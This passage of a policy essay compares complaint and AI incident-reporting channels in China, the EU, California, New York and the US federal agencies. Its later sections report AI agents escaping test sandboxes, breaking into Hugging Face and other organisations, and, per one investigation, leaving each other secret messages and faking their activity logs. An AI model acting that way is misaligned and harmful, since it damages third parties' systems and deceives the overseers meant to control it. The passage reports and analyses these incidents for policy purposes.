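Leaders benefit more clearly from the hotlines. Luoyang's hotline sent city leaders 12 analytical reports in 2025, on subjects such as tourism and consumer disputes. Haikou's produced 460 daily, weekly, monthly and special reports that year, and its work on taxis and ride-hailing led to a citywide plan to address problems with them. Beijing's annual report breaks requests down by subject, month and district, and shows that online platforms accounted for 7.1 million of them, 1.6 million more than in 2024. But it gives only one resolution rate for the whole city, so it doesn't show how many of the workers behind the 707,000 requests about pay disputes were paid.

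The department, rather than any of these AI systems, still decides whether a caller gets a refund or a repair, and it has the same staff and powers as before. AI is therefore reducing the work of gathering information much faster than the work of providing redress. Zhang Xiaojin, a Tsinghua University researcher interviewed by 郑 (2026), welcomes the change and describes hotlines as turning from a communication channel into a "governance hub" that concentrates on difficult problems and analysis. Even with this shift, officials have a reason to keep handling individual cases as long as cities grade them on what happened to each caller.

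### Complaining about an AI service

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 15 makes the provider the first place to complain. The provider must offer an easy way to submit complaints and reports, publish its procedure and its deadline for answering, deal with submissions promptly and tell people the result. The Measures don't set the deadline, so a provider can choose a long one.

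Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a shopkeeper has a conviction for fraud. She can complain to the company and, under Article 11, ask it to correct or delete her personal information. Article 18 gives users the right to complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules. If she has never used the chatbot, she has a stronger basis for complaining under Article 15, which covers complaints from the public.

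The authorities can warn the company, order it to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A correction would give the shopkeeper at least partial redress. The Measures do not provide for compensation, so she would have to seek payment for lost customers elsewhere, for example in court.

She is still better placed than the villager with the land claim, because the regulator is separate from the company and would not have to pay for the company's mistake. That advantage disappears when the government uses the AI. The Measures apply to services that generate content for the public, so they do not cover a program that a welfare office uses internally to screen applicants. An applicant wrongly rejected by such a program would have to challenge the decision through reconsideration, a court or xinfang.

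## The complaint channels of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, bans some uses of AI and sets rules for others. Unlike China's measures on generative AI, it can apply to a program that a welfare office uses to screen applicants, because it binds public bodies as well as companies. Article 85 creates a right to complain about breaches.

### "Taken into account"

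Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complainant need not have suffered harm or even used the system. Market surveillance comes from product safety law, under which inspectors check goods already on sale and can make a manufacturer fix or withdraw them.

The text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* requires complaints to be "taken into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities". Authorities handle them under procedures they set up themselves. Article 85 does not require authorities to investigate, tell the complainant what happened or put anything right for her.

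This article writes the information function into law. An inspector who hears that a toaster catches fire will try to get that model off the shelves, and leaves refunds to the shop or a court. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* likewise calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement of the AI Act". The complaint channel hasn't drifted away from redress, because the text never promised it. But lawmakers placed the article in a section headed "Remedies", and somebody who reads only the heading will expect more.

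Their answer is in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. According to the recital, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whose rights AI has harmed, and the new right adds to these. This is partly true for the refused welfare applicant in the Dutch example. She could go to court over the benefit, and data protection law entitles her to have the out-of-date entry in the register corrected.

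But the applicant first has to find out that an old entry caused the refusal. In a manual for businesses, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The recital's usefulness therefore depends on how likely the applicant is to get an explanation.

### An explanation, perhaps not until 2030

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The explanation must come from the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* sets out the conditions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.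 The system must also be a high-risk one from Annex III, which lists sensitive uses including hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits.

Avola, the Dutch city's program, may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and Avola applies rules that people wrote. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies. Lawyers could argue either way, so we assume here that the Act covers Avola.

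It is hard to say when her right begins. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were late. But the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August.

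But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so the city could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet and that nobody can claim an explanation before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists decisions like hers, and the amendments do not settle which reading is correct.

For systems already on the market, the Act will apply to suppliers and users only if the design changes significantly after the postponed date. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. On a strict reading, the applicant may have to wait until then. If a private employer uses old, unchanged software to reject a jobseeker, the jobseeker may never gain the right.

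If the city simply refused to explain, she could complain under Article 85, and the authority would take her complaint into account.

### Filing with the AI Office

Most complaints belong with national authorities, and some people may have had trouble finding theirs. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. In April 2026 the Commission's list showed a contact point for only eight of the 27 countries, three of them not yet final, and the entry for the Netherlands was blank. (A blank does not prove that a country had chosen nobody, since the Commission was still considering the notifications.)

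The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and enforces the Act, takes complaints about systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as ChatGPT, and about AI on the very large platforms and search engines that the EU designates under its Digital Services Act. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, lists Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these platforms and search engines.

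National authorities still supervise some exceptions to the first group, including AI for critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and AI from banks or police forces. They also supervise most organisations that only use a system. If an employer sorts job applications with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the employer. A complainant therefore needs to find out who trained the model, who built the product and who used it before she knows where to write.

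Suppose an AI tool on a large social platform turns a woman's holiday photo into a realistic nude. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make such images without consent, if that is their purpose or if it is a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. She can complain to the AI Office through an online form in any official EU language. She must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the breach in detail.

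She must also identify herself. The European Commission says on its page about the tool that staff need her name and contact details to assess and handle the complaint properly. PPC Land reports that the form gives another reason, to check her standing. Article 85 is open to anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, so it is unclear what staff would check. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists consumers, companies and public interest organisations among those who may use the tool. Her details let the Office ask follow-up questions, but having to give them may deter people with something humiliating to report.

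The complainant then receives a reference number to quote in later correspondence. The Commission promises confidentiality and says it will tell her if the complaint falls outside the Office's remit. On the page, it does not promise to tell her whether anyone has opened an investigation, what the investigation found or when she will hear back. The page refers her for further details to an FAQ, which the Office can rewrite without any change in the law.

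The Office may refer the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that enforces fundamental rights, if she consents and the Office considers it appropriate. This could be the most useful thing it does for her, since a data protection authority can order a company to erase personal data. The complaint would go to another regulator, whereas a xinfang office forwards most petitions to the body the petitioner is complaining about.

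When a national authority submits a reasoned request to look into a suspected breach, the AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines to act. If the Office goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome to the authority. The Act imposes no such duties towards people who complain under Article 85.

Her complaint can still lead the Office to demand information, inspect premises or order access to the system. If the Office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply, fine it and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. An order to install safeguards would make new images of her less likely, but it would not remove the copies already in circulation, and the fines go into the EU budget. She would have to seek removal and compensation under national law on privacy and image rights, which the ban leaves in place.

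The shopkeeper whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted fraudster would probably get less. A false statement about a person falls mainly under data protection law, and the Commission tells people not to use the tool to report breaches of other laws.

### Suppliers and insiders

The tool also does not accept complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which bind the makers of general-purpose models. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. For example, a novelist who thinks a company has hidden what it trained on cannot complain through the tool.

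A downstream provider, a company that builds its own AI system on somebody else's model, can complain about such breaches under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how. People who work for AI companies have a separate whistleblower tool, which the Office launched in November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

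| | Complaint tool | Downstream channel | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone | Companies that build on another company's model | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection |
| Subject | AI systems that the Office supervises | Model makers' breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | Breaches by model makers, or by providers that the Office supervises |
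| Anonymous? | No | No | Yes, if the person wishes |
| What the Commission promises | Reference number; notice if outside the remit | The same, and that it will examine the information | Updates on progress through a secure inbox |

A downstream provider has to send a signed form that explains why it qualifies and gives reasons for the complaint. This may be risky, and a small firm that depends on one supplier's model will hesitate to send one. PPC Land found in the channel's privacy statement that the company complained about can access the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a case.

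Insiders can answer the Office's questions anonymously and follow the progress of their reports. EU law has protected them from retaliation by their employers since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission statement in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

So an anonymous engineer can expect updates on her report, but the woman with the altered photo has no such assurance. This difference makes sense if the aim is to discover breaches, because the engineer knows more about them. The complaint tool could technically provide updates too, since PPC Land notes that its website also has a secure inbox.

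### Why a data protection complaint is not a petition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a much stronger right to complain than the AI Act does, and the EU's highest court has compared that right with petitioning.

The case concerned two people in Germany, UF and AB, whom courts had released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The official website showed such decisions for six months. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, copied them and kept them for three years. Lenders treat these entries as a bad sign. UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete theirs, and it refused. They complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which found that SCHUFA had acted lawfully, so they sued the authority.

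The authority argued that the right to complain was only a right of petition. On that view, a judge could check whether the authority had handled the complaint and told the complainants the outcome, but not whether the outcome was correct.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023). Article 78 of the GDPR gives people an "effective" judicial remedy against an authority's binding decisions, including decisions to reject a complaint. The judges reasoned that, to be effective, the remedy must let a court examine every relevant question of fact and law.

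The judges then noted that an authority must handle each complaint with due diligence, investigate it as far as appropriate, and respond appropriately if it finds a breach. It has wide powers to investigate. They concluded that the procedure is "not similar to that of a petition" and that its purpose is to safeguard people's rights and interests. Because authorities have so much power over those rights, the judges reasoned, courts must check their decisions more than superficially. A narrow review would also defeat the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection. The judges did not accept that full review would threaten the authorities' independence.

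The ruling still leaves an authority free to choose among suitable corrective measures. A court can decide whether the authority stayed within the limits of its discretion, but it cannot replace the authority's choice with its own. A complainant can therefore win in court without getting the measure she wanted.

The ruling favoured UF and AB on the substance. The judges held that SCHUFA could not justify keeping the entries longer than the public register did, which gave debtors a right to have them deleted. But the ruling came on 7 December 2023, only days before SCHUFA's own three-year limit would have run out for UF, who was released from debt on 17 December 2020. People with more recent entries stood to gain far more.

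A strong right to complain also depends on an authority that handles complaints. noyb's *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs* alleges that in countries such as Ireland, more than 99% of complaints went unprocessed. noyb campaigns on data protection and isn't a neutral source, but European Law Blog (2024) likewise reports that some authorities had regarded complaints as petitions. The UK regulator, whose duty to investigate also comes from the GDPR, does no more than log some complaints.

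The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 78 of the GDPR, and Article 85 does not oblige an authority to tell the complainant the outcome. A lawyer could still argue for these rights from the authorities' wide powers and the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. But the judges in the SCHUFA case started from the wording, and Article 85's phrase "taken into account" is weak. A complaint under Article 85 is much closer to the Hesse authority's view of what a complaint is.

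The two laws also differ in who can complain, which may be part of the reason. The GDPR gives the right to the person whose data is at stake, while the AI Act lets anybody complain. Lawmakers could hardly let everyone who has read about a faulty system sue over the regulator's response, but they could have given a stronger right to the people a system affects, as they did with the right to an explanation.

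### When companies report on themselves

The AI Office depends heavily on what the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models tell it about those models. Article 55 requires these companies to report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that serious incidents are defined by outcomes such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

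OpenAI reported to the Office that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that the company had filed no formal report about its agents' use in May of RubyGems, a software registry.

Independent security researchers had made that incident public and said the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly.

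Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that it had not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had, but would not say when. He added that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the planned countermeasures. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay.

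In October the Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor people's use of the models.

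The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, although several outlets call this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents broke out during tests.

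The RubyGems case shows the weakness of relying on companies' own reports. A company decides whether its own conduct counts as serious, much as the Chinese prefecture chose which complaints to pass to the province. Outsiders can correct a company's account, as the security researchers did, but the complaint tool would not have accepted a complaint that OpenAI had breached Article 55. Even if the Office fines OpenAI, Hugging Face will have to seek any compensation elsewhere.

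### The six questions

Four of the six questions have fairly short answers, and the GDPR comes out ahead on three of them.

| Question | Complaint to the AI Office | Complaint under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file, and about what? | Anyone, about breaches of the AI Act by systems that the Office supervises | The person whose data is at stake, or an organisation acting for her |
| Must the receiver answer, and by when? | No deadline; the Commission promises notice if the complaint is outside the remit | Yes; she can sue if she hears nothing within three months |
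| Can it order a remedy? | It can make a company comply with the Act, but cannot award compensation | It can order correction or erasure, but cannot award compensation |
| Can the complainant appeal outside the receiver? | The Act provides no appeal; the European Ombudsman can only recommend | Yes, to a court that reviews facts and law |

In proceedings over an AI system, the company has a right of access to the Office's file, subject to confidentiality, but the amendments give the complainant no such right. The Office must publish its decisions when it finds a breach, accepts binding commitments from a company or closes proceedings without finding a breach, but this duty does not cover complaints that never led to proceedings. The Commission's pages on the three channels give no figures for complaints received, so readers cannot work out from them how often a complaint leads to anything.

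The Act does not rank the Office by how many complaints it receives, so the Office loses little by recording one and has no reason to copy the Chinese officials who paid to have registrations deleted. It can also ignore a complaint with little consequence, because the complainant has no deadline to enforce.

The 2026 amendments give the Office one incentive to act, since it can recover the full cost of its work from a company it finds in breach. Well-documented complaints should therefore be cheap to pursue. A complaint from somebody who suspects a breach but cannot prove it may take just as much staff time, and the Office cannot be sure of recovering the money. Few people outside an AI company will have proof.

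## California's incident portal and the New York and Illinois laws

California requires less paperwork than the EU's AI Office does, but it promises even less in return. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a transparency law for companies that build the most powerful AI models. It also requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to run a portal for reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents, and members of the public may also do so.

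Before the governor signed the bill, CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* said it would give the public and company insiders an easy way to alert the authorities. Filing a report is easy, but very few harms qualify for one.

### A broken arm might count

The law applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose developers used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an incident is critical if it fits one of four descriptions:

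- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

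A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The shopkeeper whom a chatbot called a fraudster, the woman with the altered photo and the refused welfare applicant have nothing to report under these definitions, because none of them suffered a physical injury or lost close to a billion dollars.

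Suppose, however, that an AI agent running warehouse machinery ignores an order to stop, and a conveyor belt breaks a worker's arm. This could be a loss of control that caused bodily injury, though the law does not define loss of control. The portal must collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The worker can give the date and describe her injury, but she probably doesn't know which company's model the agent ran on, let alone how much computing power was used to train it. She will therefore struggle to explain why the incident qualifies.

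The emergency office (Cal OES) "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public, so even a perfect public report may go unread. No provision requires the office to acknowledge the worker's report, investigate it, tell her the outcome or put anything right. Its page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers a confidential portal but does not promise a reply.

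On paper, China gives the villager with the land claim stronger rights than California's portal gives the worker: a receipt, a written opinion and two reviews, all with deadlines. The worker has to look elsewhere for help, but SB 53 preserves her existing rights and remedies, including any right to sue. It also requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact them, but it does not require them to reply.

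Under SB 53, as in the EU, an employee who warns about a danger can expect more follow-up than a person harmed by it. Large developers must let staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Such an employee can also sue over retaliation. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way anyway.

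This is consistent with the law's original purpose, since nobody promised the worker a remedy. The legislature's findings present incident reports as a way for government to monitor and respond to risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, also describes its aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy.

### Who reads the reports

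Developers must report a critical safety incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither rule requires developers to notify the person harmed by their model.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law because the legislature thought releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The worker therefore could not use that law to get the company's account of her accident. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

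From 1 January 2027, the office is due to send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the public should eventually learn something from it. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates up to 2038 and no filing yet. The reports may contain little detail because few companies build frontier models. If those companies report only one or two incidents in a year, the office can hardly describe them without identifying the companies involved.

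A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, the attorney general would also have received the reports, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The legislature later gave that job to the emergency office, so the office that receives the reports cannot sue for the penalty.

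### A breach below the threshold

The law's first serious test came within seven months. The public first learned of the incident on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents built on its models were responsible. It had been testing internally how well the models could hack, and they had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

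On 10 August, the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, who helps run the emergency office's homeland security division, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

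That is a fair description of the law. If an ordinary thief steals customer data from an AI company, the state learns nothing new about AI. But the Hugging Face breach was not an ordinary theft, and it is hard to think of an incident that could have been more informative to a state gathering evidence about frontier models.

Snow may still have been right about the wording. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with each part of the definition. Three of the four descriptions require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred, which left only the one about deception. It has three conditions:

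- The models must have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable in July, when public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true as well, because the evaluation measured hacking skill and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. (KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the exclusion is narrower than that.)
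- The incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This was the hardest condition to meet, since nobody suffered physical injury and the financial damage was limited.

The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had answered about two weeks before the investigation was published. The law may still not cover the breach because of its third condition.

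Under the definition, a developer must report an incident only if it involved deception and increased the risk to the public. Arnold and Llerena also object that people often cannot judge either condition until they have the information that a report is supposed to provide.

METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI allowed. They looked at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. They agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated the incident and fixed the problems. The public therefore has a fairly good account of what the agents did but a poor one of what the company knew. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made much the same complaint to Mission Local, though he thought the researchers had done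 a good job.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until January.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need a report from the portal to investigate or sue OpenAI. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).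 In the suit, he also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices in every industry. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the suit asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its test environments better, restricting their internet access and spending more on monitoring.

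### What companies do without a duty

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in some detail and reported it to the EU's AI Office, but companies have been less open about other cases. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the breach. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

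California's disclosure rules can be stricter for companies that are hacked than for developers whose AI models do the hacking. KQED points out that the state requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but no comparable rule requires AI developers to tell the public when their agents have broken into a system.

Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar for a critical safety incident. The emergency office's first annual report could therefore truthfully record no such incidents for a year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' systems. A legislator who relied on the report would be badly informed, even though nobody had hidden anything in the way county officials did when they paid to have petition registrations deleted in Beijing.

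### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. But Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define the term identically, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not be reportable under any of them. When an incident does qualify, fast reporting matters if other companies need a warning, but it can also get in the way of stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest that in such cases a developer could send a simple notice first and the full report later.

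They also criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing what companies tell the state about the risks of using their own models internally. They write that surprising findings would be much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

New York's main addition is a new office, DIGIT, which will both monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). California divides these jobs between the emergency office and the attorney general. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that both need access to specialised expertise to evaluate critical safety incidents. A dedicated office should build this expertise more easily, and it will not have to pass cases to another agency for action. But the narrow definition still applies, so DIGIT cannot punish a company for not disclosing an incident that the company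 had no duty to report.

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, also opened a portal where AI workers can confidentially report unsafe conduct, according to *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026). This could partly solve the problem with the definition, because an engineer can report worrying conduct before anyone has suffered the harm that triggers a developer's duty to report. The portal was not designed for the warehouse worker, because she does not work in AI.

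Federal rules could eventually replace the companies' reports to California. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. SB 53 allows the emergency office to accept compliance with a federal regime that is at least as strict, even if California does not receive reports under it. Companies could then report only to the federal government, and the state would depend on federal officials to share what they learned.

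### Proposals to fix the reports

OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he had signed it. In August 2026 it asked the state to make SB 53 stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover an agent that corrupted a hospital's records without exposing them.

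Two proposals from that autumn go further. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September, starts from the fact that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports. The first of its seven recommendations is to include near misses, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does in its working definition of an incident.

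Matias and Zhang published a memo on New York's law in October. They object to defining the law's scope by the computing power and money that went into a model, because people can now build capable agents on much smaller models. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto had shown that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When someone downloads an open model and runs it, its developer cannot see what goes wrong, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain. They also warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

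Every proposal in the table would give governments better information. They differ a great deal in what they would do for the warehouse worker.

| Proposal | Source | What an injured person would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | GovAI | Nothing directly; it may prevent some injuries |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | GovAI | An official record of more cases, including some like hers |
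| Investigate serious cases independently | GovAI | Evidence, if she can see the findings |
| Make agents easier to trace | GovAI | The name of the company responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | GovAI | Evidence for a lawsuit |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | GovAI | Nothing, and possibly a loss |
| Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons | GovAI | Protection for the next person |
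| Judge risk by autonomy, setting and tools, not computing power | Matias and Zhang | A better chance that her case falls under the law |
| Collect reports along the whole supply chain | Matias and Zhang | More companies that have to give an account |
| Set standards for reports and for analysis after an incident | Matias and Zhang | Little directly |
| Make reporting cheaper and control conflicts of interest | Matias and Zhang | An easier form to fill in |

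Tracing an incident to the company behind the model would probably help an injured warehouse worker most, because she can't bring a claim against a company she can't name. Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's testing. If a technology company can be left not knowing where an attack came from, the worker has little chance of finding out whose model was running the conveyor belt.

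Independent investigations and better records would help in court, but California's exemption from public records law makes it harder for her to see what the state receives. She might have to sue first and ask the court to order the company to hand over its evidence.

A safe harbour protects companies that report incidents early from some of the consequences. If it shields them only from state penalties, the government learns about more incidents and the worker loses nothing. If it also limited private claims, the government would still learn more, but the worker would lose compensation.

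Neither list includes a duty to answer people who report harm, or to tell injured people that a company has reported the incident that injured them.

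## Two US consumer complaint systems: the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Two US federal agencies receive millions of complaints a year and handle them very differently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, enters each report in a database for law enforcement and tells the person who filed it that the agency does not resolve individual cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, banks and credit bureaus, sends each complaint to the company and sets a deadline for a response.

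### A mother's report about ChatGPT

In March 2025 a woman in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication, and she asked for help. WIRED later obtained her complaint and about 200 others that mentioned ChatGPT through a public records request. The complaints dated from January 2023 to August 2025. Seven described severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises, but most were about ordinary annoyances, such as a subscription that was hard to cancel.

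A report like the mother's goes into Consumer Sentinel, a database that police forces and other agencies can search. The FTC offers general advice on what to do next. It does not ask OpenAI for an answer, and it does not have to tell her what its staff did with her report. The FTC states these limits openly, as Kang Xiaoguang wanted China's petition offices to do.

Consumer Sentinel reports can still lead to redress for a group. If the FTC finds a pattern in them, it can sue the company and sometimes win refunds, though a refund would do little for the son in Utah. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not recover consumers' money through the legal route it had mostly used.

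His mother's report is also easy to miss. Consumer Sentinel received about 6.5 million reports in 2024 alone, so 200 about ChatGPT over two and a half years would hardly show up in a table of trends, and someone would have to search for them.

### Did the complaints lead to the subpoenas?

The FTC has investigated AI companies twice since then. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

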